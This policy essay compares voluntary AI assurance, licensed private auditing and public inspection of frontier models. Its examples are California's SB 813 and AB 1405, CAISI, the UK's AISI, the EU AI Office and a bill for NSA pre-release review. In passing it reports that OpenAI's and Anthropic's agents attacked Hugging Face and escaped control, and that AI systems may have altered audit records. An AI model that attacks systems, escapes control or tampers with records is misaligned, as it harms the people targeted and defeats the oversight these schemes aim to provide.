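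Ball also offers weaker versions. The law could limit full protection to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Or it could give certified developers a "rebuttable presumption", meaning a court would assume they had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise.

### Fathom's IVOs

Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for this kind of oversight, calls the private bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). Its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes a voluntary scheme in which a state government sets the outcomes after consulting the public. IVOs then set technical criteria for those outcomes and check the models of companies that apply. A company that passes receives a seal of approval, and each state can decide whether to add legal protection. A model that falls below the criteria loses its certificate, and an IVO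 that becomes too close to the industry loses its licence.

Hadfield has since supported this version. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, she and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, list four jobs that only a government can do: make value judgements on the public's behalf, set minimum rules for every company, decide who is liable for harm, and license the overseers. They would let the government revoke an IVO's licence if its plan proved misleading, if it lost its independence, or if changes in technology made its methods obsolete.

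Hadfield and Freedman criticise voluntary standards because they bind only the companies that opt in, yet Fathom's scheme is also voluntary. They answer that existing institutions could create most of the demand. Insurers could charge verified developers less, government departments could refuse to buy unverified systems, and an IVO's report would help a developer facing a lawsuit. Few developers would stay out if these incentives were strong enough, but otherwise the most careless would have the least reason to apply.

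### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues focus first on audit quality. They propose a body to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American non-profit that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The body would write standards, subject to final government approval, accredit auditors, inspect their work and investigate failures. It could fine auditors, withdraw their accreditation or refer serious cases to the authorities.

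As a non-profit, the body could pay more than the government does, and it would need to in order to hire people who could otherwise work for the developers. It could also check an audit without waiting for a disaster, by giving a second auditor the same access and seeing whether that auditor reached the same conclusion. This partly addresses the problem of measuring rare outcomes, although two auditors who use the same flawed test would make the same mistake.

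Brundage and colleagues want several governments to have the power to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controls the body. They also want many members to come from outside both the AI industry and the auditing profession. Since legislation may take years, they hope pressure from customers, investors and insurers will keep auditors up to standard in the meantime.

Ball would give legal protection to the developer, whereas Brundage and colleagues are mainly concerned with protecting the auditor. A small auditing firm could face an enormous lawsuit from a developer whose share price fell after a critical report, and might refuse to examine the riskiest systems for that reason. Brundage and colleagues support a narrow "safe harbour" for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, but warn against drafting it so loosely that neither the developer nor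 the auditor would be liable for harm that the audit should have caught.

The people behind these proposals overlap a good deal. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper, and he and a member of Fathom's staff both helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their agreement on the basic idea is therefore weaker evidence than four separate endorsements would be. Disagreements over compulsion and liability may be more informative because they persist even among people who know one another's work well.

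### California's two laws

California has put some of these ideas into law. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a category of state-designated IVOs, and AB 1405, which makes AI auditors register with the state. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

#### SB 813

SB 813 was originally much closer to Ball's proposal. According to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version let the state's attorney general designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. Each body needed a plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control. In a lawsuit over an injury, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care if the model was certified when the injury happened.

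Legislators later dropped that presumption. Another version would have created a state commission to publish two sets of standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes these as minimum standards, based on existing legal duties, and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond them. Legislators also removed the commission and its standards before the final vote.

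The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the job to the state's existing Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and a procedure for applying. It must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. That company may pay the IVO at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

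The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. They have to cover six kinds of failure:

- not following appropriate standards
- serious misstatements in an application, audit report or required disclosure
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
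- lapses in cybersecurity

An IVO that commits one of these failures does not automatically lose its status, because the law only requires the agency to consider such failures. Losing the designation may also matter less than losing a licence under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, because the designation is optional and an auditor without it could apparently continue to work as an ordinary registered auditor.

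Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information, but it must describe what it redacted and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market starts with the government deciding what outcome a developer must achieve. SB 813 leaves out this step because it doesn't set a maximum level of risk. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant is good enough to use them. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups may recommend something more specific, but the law doesn't require them to.

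The legal reward for being audited is small and vague. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Mondaq (2026), in a summary for businesses, suggests that courts may treat an audit as a point in the developer's favour. The wording doesn't guarantee this, because it refers to whether an audit happened and not to whether the developer passed. The victim's lawyer could presumably also use an audit that had warned the developer of the fault.

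#### AB 1405

AB 1405 applies to everyone who sells AI audits in California, whether or not they want IVO status. According to Mondaq, auditors must register before offering or carrying out a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of the safety policy that California's SB 53 requires of large frontier developers would probably count, but a test of a model's capabilities, unconnected to any legal duty, might not.

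To register, an auditor gives the agency its contact details, its qualifications, the laws it audits against, and a written procedure that refers to recognised standards. It doesn't have to pass an examination. The rules for conducting audits are stricter. An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not assess its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the subject of that audit at the audited company within the past 12 months.

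Every report must set out the scope, results, supporting evidence and limitations of the audit, the steps needed to fix any problems, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. Private assessors have so far not covered that last item. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If the agency confirms a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

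#### The governor's order

On 18 September Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which speeds up both laws. The agency now has to publish its IVO criteria and procedures by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813. It must also open the register of auditors in 2027, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the date.

The order also called for the agency to work with national experts on stronger measures, with recommendations due by 16 November 2026. The recommendations were to cover placing IVOs inside frontier companies and having them check the companies' safety policies, transparency reports and risk assessments. The order also raised the possibility of a "kill switch" that the government could verify, and of making companies report more incidents in which they lose control of an AI system.

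#### Support and opposition

Fathom was the official source of SB 813 (Senate Rules Committee, *SB 813*, 2026). The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investment organisation, supported both bills and called them complementary. The Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026), and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 37 to 0. By then the bill neither shielded developers from lawsuits nor obliged them to do anything, so these votes don't show how much support a compulsory scheme would have.

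The main opposition in principle comes from people who prefer the voluntary model. Cato's praise for the accord's unlicensed auditors implies that it prefers a market in which auditors don't need state permission. Supporters of strong liability worry instead that a certificate could make it harder for courts to make careless developers pay damages.

| Scheme | Must developers have an audit? | Who sets the standard? | What does the developer gain? | What can a bad auditor lose? |
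|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Yes | Government sets the outcome, private regulators choose the method | Compliance with the law | Its licence |
| Ball | No | Licensed private bodies | Protection from tort claims over users' misuse | Its licence, along with its clients' protection |
| Fathom | No | Government sets the outcome, IVOs write the criteria | A seal of approval, and legal protection if the state offers it | Its licence |
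| Brundage and colleagues | Not at first, but customers, insurers and public buyers would press for one | A non-profit oversight body, with government approval | Greater trust from customers and insurers | Its accreditation, plus possible fines |
| SB 813, IVO criteria due by May 2027 | No | The state sets criteria for IVOs, which propose their own methods | Evidence that a court can consider | Its designation as an IVO |
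| AB 1405, registration compulsory from 2029 | No | Auditors follow written procedures that refer to recognised standards | No specific legal benefit | Its place on the register |

### Other states and Congress

Illinois has imposed a stronger mandate than California, requiring annual independent audits under S.B. 315. Connecticut has chosen an IVO pilot. An Ohio bill would keep the reward that California dropped. As Hadfield and Freedman describe it, a developer that submitted to verification by a licensed IVO would earn a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care.

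A developer operating nationwide could therefore need an audit in one state, gain legal protection from it in a second, and be unsure of its value in a third. Fathom proposes that states recognise one another's standards, much as they do with driving licences. Ball would prefer a single federal scheme, partly because federal agencies have more of the expertise needed to judge the private bodies. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would create a federal scheme with licensing by the Commerce Department, and would pre-empt state law. Pre-emption would spare developers from having to follow different rules in each state, but it would also stop states from imposing stricter ones if the federal licensing proved weak.

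### Whether certifiers would compete to please their clients

A developer that can choose its certifier may choose the most lenient one, which gives each certifier a reason to set slightly lower requirements than its rivals. Licensing alone does not remove this incentive, since every certifier competing this way could hold a valid licence.

Hadfield and Clark reply that the government would test the results, and that certifiers would report rivals who cheated to win business. The second point is plausible in a large market. But in a market of three or four firms that all depend on the same few developers, a certifier might keep quiet about a competitor's weak audit if its own audits would also fail inspection.

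Ball's collective penalty gives developers a reason to avoid a lax certifier, but it could make the commission afraid to act. If one body certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. Officials might overlook serious misconduct to avoid that, and the certifier would know it. A transition period for innocent clients would make revocation easier but weaken the deterrent. A range of smaller penalties, such as the fines that Brundage and colleagues propose, would probably be more useful, because a supervisor could impose them without disrupting the whole market.

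Supervisors would still have to inspect the audits regularly, as the PCAOB does with financial audits. SB 813 gives California's agency procedures for removing a bad IVO but does not explicitly require routine inspections of its work. The annual reports cover methods and funding, but an IVO could describe excellent methods and still apply them carelessly.

### Whether a shortage of auditors would keep firms out

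If every frontier developer needed a licensed auditor, the largest companies could outbid everyone else for the best of the field's few hundred specialists and book them months ahead. A new developer with a safe model might then find nobody available to certify it. New auditing firms could also struggle if only established ones could satisfy the licensing authority.

California has made it easy for auditors to register, which mostly requires disclosure. Licensed accountants in good standing with the state's accountancy board automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting rules. SB 813 also requires the agency to accept suitable existing audits where practicable, so that companies don't pay twice for the same work. These choices increase the number of registered auditors more than the number of people who can tell whether a model has a hidden dangerous ability, which accountants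 don't normally learn to do.

Supervision costs money as well. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of the bill. If fees from 50 auditors covered all of that, each would pay between $100,000 and $200,000 a year. A fee that size might drive out a small research group, though a large consultancy could easily absorb it.

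Brundage and colleagues propose training more auditors and grading their qualifications. An accredited cybersecurity specialist would not also need to be an expert in biology. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, and academic researchers could train as auditors and earn extra income. Ball expects AI tools to let small teams do far more than they can now. That may help with routine checks, although the Hugging Face investigators found their AI agents much less reliable than human researchers.

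A government could also phase in the audit requirement. The advance announcement in Hadfield and Clark's plan could also give new auditing firms time to form and raise money. If the start date arrived before there were enough auditors, the government would have to choose between delaying the requirement and accepting hurried audits.

### Whether legal protection would outlast the evidence

Ball wants private bodies to audit each developer once a year, but he notes that developers already update their models' weights almost weekly. A developer might therefore make around 50 updates between audits while keeping the same legal protection. Most of these updates would probably be harmless, but the evidence behind the certificate would be weakest just before the next audit.

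Certifying the company instead of the model helps a little. Ball prefers this because developers change their models so often that "the model" may soon stop being a useful unit to regulate, while the company is likely to remain one. An auditor could check that the company tests every update properly, without having to test each update itself. If the certifier discovered that the company had later skipped those tests, it could withdraw the protection.

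The early version of SB 813 had a related flaw. Its presumption depended on whether the model was certified when the injury happened, so a developer could have benefited from a certificate that was valid but badly out of date. The plaintiff could have challenged the presumption, but would have needed evidence held mostly by the developer.

Brundage and colleagues' idea that a finding should lapse when its conditions change would fit well here. The law could end the protection as soon as a developer removed a safeguard or gave an agent much wider permissions, without waiting for the certifier to act. Developers would object that they could lose protection over a technicality, and courts would have to decide which changes mattered.

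California's final wording largely avoids the problem because it promises so little. A judge can give a recent, thorough audit a lot of weight and ignore an old one. But developers can't know beforehand how much an audit will help them in court, so the wording gives them little reason to pay for one. A stronger promise would give them more reason to take part, but it would also do more damage if the audit was wrong or out of date. A presumption limited to the risks and model versions that the auditor examined therefore seems safer than Ball's full protection, at least until auditors have a better record of catching serious faults.

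### Whether auditors would have records to check

An auditor who arrives in March to find out why managers approved a launch in January depends on what the company recorded at the time. Staff may have forgotten the details, or may remember them in a way that suits the company. If nobody saved the test results, the access logs or the messages in which an engineer objected, even a licensed auditor won't be able to recover them.

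Even extensive records may be unreliable if the AI systems under investigation could have altered them, a possibility the Hugging Face assessors could not rule out.

California's new record-keeping duties fall on auditors, who must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years under AB 1405. This will help anyone who later checks their work. SB 813 does not require developers to log what their models do or how managers make safety decisions. SB 53 requires certain frontier developers to report safety incidents, but a report written afterwards is a poor substitute for a log made at the time.

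Supporters of licensing can reasonably reply that a private regulator could demand the records itself. Hadfield and Clark imagine a regulator of self-driving cars that receives data from the vehicles and a regulator of banks that samples transactions automatically. A regulator of frontier AI could require tamper-resistant logs from the first day of a training run. This would work best if developers had to hire a regulator, because under a voluntary scheme a developer with poor records could decide not to apply.

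Placing IVOs inside frontier companies, one of the measures Newsom asked the experts to consider, would also help. An IVO on the premises could attend a launch meeting and copy the test results the same day. But as SB 813 stands, the company could refuse to let the IVO in.

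## The case for public inspection

A state inspector with a legal right of entry would not need a company's permission to inspect its systems. Supporters of public inspection are mostly content to let private firms do routine checks, but they want the state to run the most sensitive tests itself and to have the power to demand evidence and stop a release.

### Why some checks might belong to the state

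Some tests require secret information. To judge whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon, testers need to know which steps usually cause attempts to fail, and governments classify much of that knowledge. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey who has proposed compulsory government reviews, says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace those reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

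The need for secrecy supports using testers whom the state trusts, but they could work for an outside body, because a government can give security clearances to people it does not employ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the Defense Department already has contracts with research centres that have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity.

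A wrong judgment about a model's safety may also be impossible to undo. If a developer publishes a model's weights and someone then discovers that the model can design a dangerous virus, the developer can't recall the copies, and lawsuits would come too late to prevent the harm. Many of the people at risk would never have used the product, so neither the developer nor an auditor it hired has an obvious right to accept the risk for them.

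A government can also demand documents that a company withholds, and can sometimes block the product. A private assessor can only object in its report or withdraw. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls in 2026 to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which no auditor could have done.

The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* compares AI with cars, which US government researchers crash-test. The researchers publish the data and use it to set national safety standards. Inspecting AI would be harder because there is still no standard way to test how safely an AI agent acts, even on a simple task such as booking a flight.

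### A three-step test

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, offer a way to divide the work between the state and private firms. They studied nine auditing regimes, nearly all American, in fields such as aviation, nuclear power, medical devices and accounting. From these they derived three questions to ask about any check:

1. How critical is it? A check is more critical if the possible harm to outsiders is large, the risks are uncertain, the auditor must see sensitive information, or the developer's claims are expensive to verify. Critical checks need a public body, or private experts whom a public body appoints.
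2. Who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, or could build them? This matters more when the check is less critical. Private firms have the advantage when there are many products to examine.
3. Which kind of auditor offers the mix of independence and resources that the check requires?

For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in testing for critical risks when the tests require access to a model's inner workings or to sensitive information. A testing team might include officials, state-appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. Under public supervision, private auditors would audit how companies manage risk, carry out most security audits, and run standard tests that need only the model's ordinary interface. The public body would accredit these auditors and penalise poor work.

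A private firm could therefore count the coding agent's wrongful deletions and check whether managers followed the release procedure. Government testers, or experts they appointed, would test whether the underlying model could attack a power grid with its safeguards off. Security audits are harder to assign to either group. A report on how a developer protects its model weights would be useful to a spy, so Stein and colleagues make an exception for some of these audits.

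Current practice looks quite different. METR and Apollo are doing deep technical work on unreleased models at the developers' invitation, but under the test, that work would go to the state or its appointees. No private assessor has published the kind of management audit that private firms would do under the test.

The small number of frontier developers makes public inspection more practical, since a public body can examine six companies more easily than 6,000. By contrast, Hadfield and Clark feared that a market of competing regulators might not work with so few clients.

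#### How many inspectors

Stein and colleagues also roughly estimated how many staff a public body would need. They counted the people who do this work at American regulators and scaled the numbers to a US AI industry worth $25 billion, its approximate size in 2024. Staffing at the level of medical device regulation would mean 100 to 200 people, compared with 600 to 900 for aviation and 1,250 to 2,000 for nuclear cybersecurity. They concluded that a large jurisdiction such as the United States could need hundreds of staff, including many technical specialists.

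They acknowledge that an industry's size is an imperfect guide to how much auditing it needs. A developer can double its sales without training another model. Still, even the lowest of these three figures is a hundred people.

#### Weaknesses of the test

The test depends heavily on how dangerous advanced AI will be, which people dispute. Stein and colleagues scored each field from 1 to 3 on the pressures that shape its auditing, including the criticality factors, market concentration and public attention. Accounting averaged 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on how dangerous it proves and how the market develops. Someone who expects modest harm can accept the method and still prefer private auditors.

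Stein and colleagues studied who does the auditing in each field but did not directly measure whether the audits work. Aviation is one of their main examples of heavy public involvement, yet the Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. Financial securities come near the bottom of their ranking, although bad credit ratings helped cause the 2008 crisis. A government that copied existing arrangements could copy their mistakes. The four criticality factors are still sensible things to ask about, but the nine cases are weak evidence that the resulting division of work would make AI safer.

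### What the British and American institutes do

Both governments already test frontier models, but only by agreement with the developers.

In May 2026 CAISI, the American testing centre, signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted these five companies as all the major American developers, which leaves out Meta. The agreements cover tests before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and testers can work in classified settings with experts from other agencies. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

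This access is good for finding out what a model can do, but nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on the results. Transformer reports that CAISI apparently tested an Anthropic model days before the block, but that its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. CAISI also played only a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

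Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no direct regulatory powers either, yet more of its results have reached the public. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and neither company credits CAISI with any. This comparison slightly favours AISI, because developers decide what to list and some American findings may be classified. But it shows that a public institute without such powers can find faults in the newest models.

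Money probably explains part of the difference. CAISI receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan, which brings CAISI's total this year to about $15 million. It says AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

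Developers have far more money than CAISI or AISI. At the $800,000 that some new PhDs can earn in industry, CAISI's yearly allocation of $10 million would pay for twelve people, with almost nothing left for computing. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about $400,000 in computing credits for the Hugging Face investigation alone, equal to 4% of that allocation. The $183 billion of venture capital linked to Anthropic and OpenAI is more than 2,000 times what Britain spends on AISI each year, though the venture capital total is not an annual budget.

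#### Testing under the June order

President Trump's order of 2 June added a second American scheme, aimed at hacking. National security officials use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as "covered". Participating developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

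The administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*) but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It later refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them and reached an agreement with the government (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). A bank or hospital that wants to know whether a model is safe therefore learns very little from the framework.

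### The European Union's powers

The European Union's AI Act lets officials demand evidence from frontier developers. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers can show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice or by other means.

The code's safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if the signatory looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. This second exception could matter a good deal in a field with a few hundred specialists. Since the developer chooses the evaluators, the requirement is closer to private auditing than to public inspection.

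The European Commission's AI Office provides public inspection of frontier AI models, and gained its enforcement powers over them on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can require documents and other information, and can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. The Commission can ultimately remove a model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

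#### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. The office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

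On 6 November, after the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, the European Commission asked both companies for further details on how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

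In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. There is no public record of the Commission evaluating a frontier model itself, ordering one off the market or fining a developer under these rules. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quotes unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January.

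Those proceedings may depend on an exemption for research. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and lawyers disagree about whether the act covers such incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the attacks as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applied, Europe's inspectors might be unable to punish some of the conduct that most alarmed the public.

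Three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain in an open letter that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers say about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its own testing. It will hold a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* raises the question of whether a regulator should grade the evaluators.

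### Compulsory review before release

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would make government testing compulsory in the United States. The National Security Agency (NSA) would examine the most powerful models before their first release and again after any substantial modification. Developers would have to hand over the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned use. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

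Each review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

When Gottheimer announced the bill, he said, "This isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation" (New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*). If both chambers don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse, and he would probably have to introduce it again. Senators have also been negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

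| Arrangement | Must developers take part? | What officials can examine | Can they stop a release? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Models that developers supply | No | Found faults in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable |
| CAISI | No | Models, often with fewer or no safeguards | No | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| US order of June 2026 | No | Covered models, for up to 30 days | No | Framework finished but unpublished as of September |
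| EU AI Office | Yes | Documents, then the model itself | The Commission can take a model off the market | Information requests only, as of early December |
| Gottheimer's bill | Yes | Models, training information, safety tests and release plans | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline | Not law |

### Staff and money

The United States does not yet spend enough on civilian testing to run a scheme like Gottheimer's. If the six companies in the White House accord each submitted a model every two months, and each review took 30 days, about three reviews would be under way at any time. Stein and colleagues assume that some tests need up to a dozen auditors for a single threat, and the bill covers at least four threats: cyber, chemical, biological and radiological. Three reviews staffed at that level would need 144 people, or 288 if every review took 60 days. The NSA is far larger than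 CAISI, but it would have to take these people off other work or compete with everyone else for the same few hundred specialists.

Supporters can reply that Congress could fix this. One bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, House appropriators' current ceiling, and another draft would authorise $100 million. Stein and colleagues also suggest charging the industry fees. Pay may matter less than sceptics think, since CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led model alignment work at OpenAI. The capacity objection is well supported in the United States but much weaker in Britain, where a better-funded institute is producing useful results.

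### Speed

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. But the 30 days in Gottheimer's bill are close to the 20 working days that an independent evaluation often needs, according to AEF-1, the private evaluators' own standard. A developer that thinks 30 days is too long is therefore objecting to careful testing in general, whether public or private.

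Updates are a bigger difficulty. Ball noted that developers change their models' weights almost weekly. Developers would spend much of the year waiting if the NSA counted most of those changes as substantial, but if it counted hardly any, a model could become very different from the version the agency had reviewed. The bill's deadline protects companies from endless delay, but it would also let models through unchecked if the agency were overloaded.

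Nobody knows how long compulsory reviews would take, because neither the United States nor the EU has begun them. Enforcement after an incident has been slow in Europe. METR and Redwood published their findings on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it happened, whereas the European Commission had not opened formal proceedings after more than four months. The Commission spends part of that time giving companies a fair chance to respond, which a government must do before it punishes anyone.

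### Political interference

This objection has the most evidence, nearly all of it from the United States. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments. Burns's successor resigned in July after three months, as SC Media reported in *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*, and the centre has had only an acting director since. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The administration has also renamed the centre CAISSI, adding a letter for "Super Intelligence".

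The block on Mythos and Fable is more troubling because it was a decision about real products. Transformer describes it as the result of presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders competing for influence. The state used a power that no private auditor has, but its own technical experts had little say in the decision.

Some people think that closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention. Britain offers some support for this, since AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute appears to have more influence across government than CAISI does. The problem in Washington may therefore be CAISI's lack of legal protection more than its closeness to the president. Congress could make CAISI harder to sideline by writing its duties into law, and could require it to publish its results, though a determined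 administration could still appoint a weak director.

Private assessors also face pressure, because developers can limit their access or stop inviting them. Anyone who rejects public testing because of political interference therefore has to explain why commercial influence would do less damage.

### Concentrated power

An agency that can delay a release can use that power for other purposes. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called the move "Orwellian", according to Tom's Hardware. The label did not come from a safety inspection, but if the Pentagon could apply it with its existing powers, developers have reason to worry about what officials might demand in return for a favourable review.

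The choice of the NSA adds to the concern because the agency breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its work, and it would receive early access to some of the best hacking tools in the world. An inspector that also wanted to use those tools might not want a developer to remove the abilities that make them dangerous.

Under the June order, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes. It wants federally funded research centres, which take no money from the developers, to assess the evaluations before the agencies make the final decision. It also wants public criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive early access to models.

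These safeguards would make errors and favouritism easier to detect, but would take some extra time. Gottheimer's bill takes a small step in the same direction by having the Commerce Department write the regulations and the NSA carry out the reviews, although both would still answer to the same president.

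## What welfare pluralism says about public and private provision

Voluntary assurance, licensed auditing and public inspection differ mainly in how much of the work they leave to the state. Social policy scholars have debated a similar choice since the 1970s about welfare services such as care for old people and shelter for the homeless. Welfare pluralists hold that several sectors supply welfare and that the state should not try to supply all of it. Their work can help in considering whether a public regulator would strengthen private assurance or crowd it out, but only by analogy, since they were not writing about AI.

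### Four sources of welfare

The idea became well known in Britain through the Wolfenden Committee, which two charitable trusts set up and funded, according to AIM25's *Wolfenden Committee on Voluntary Services*. Its report, *The Future of Voluntary Organisations* (1978), described four sectors: informal (families, friends and neighbours), commercial (companies), statutory (public authorities) and voluntary (charities and similar organisations). An old woman who can no longer cook might eat with her daughter, buy meals from a company, or have them delivered by the council or a charity.

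The Wolfenden committee wanted a long-term strategy based on what the sectors could contribute and how they related to one another, but it was vague about what should happen next. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, *Voluntary Organisations Wolfenden Report*), one member who broadly welcomed the report complained that it made too few definite proposals.

Several sectors provided welfare long before the committee named them. *Making sense of the mixed economy of welfare* (1992) argues that people were largely mistaken to think Britain had a purely state system after 1945. Thane (2009), in *The Voluntary Sector in British Society*, describes how the state took over work that voluntary bodies had pioneered, starting with schools, and then cooperated with those bodies more and more closely.

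In *Social Welfare and the Failure of the State* (1981), Roger Hadley and Stephen Hatch used welfare pluralism to criticise how Britain ran its social services. They objected to centralised provision, not to how much the state spent, and proposed alternatives in which ordinary people took part. Pluralists of this kind worry that a dominant state displaces voluntary effort and local knowledge. A neighbour may know that an old woman won't open her door to strangers, but a council department probably doesn't. If the council appears to have taken over her care, the neighbour may stop visiting.

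Norman Johnson's *The welfare state in transition* (1987) covers the theory and practice of welfare pluralism. In *Part of the welfare mix*, Evers (1995) questions whether the voluntary sector has clear borders. He describes it as an area between the market, the state and private households, and its organisations as hybrids that combine resources and ways of working from different sectors. For example, a charity might hold a council contract, charge some users and depend on volunteers.

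### Who provides, who pays and who regulates

One organisation can provide a service while another pays for it and a third regulates it. For example, a charity might run a care home, the council might pay most residents' fees, and a public inspector might have the power to close the home. If the council stopped paying, many residents would be worse off, even though the same charity would still run the home under the same inspector.

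Lester Salamon, an American scholar of non-profits, showed how common such arrangements were in *Of Market Failure, Voluntary Failure, and Third-Party Government* (1987). The US government relied more on non-profits than on its own agencies to deliver the human services it funded, and non-profits received more money from government than from any other single source. *Government Nonprofit Cooperation* (Salamon and Toepler, 2015) cites one case in which government support for non-profits was four times as large as private giving. Salamon and Toepler think scholars overlooked this partnership partly because existing theories gave reasons to doubt that it could or should exist.

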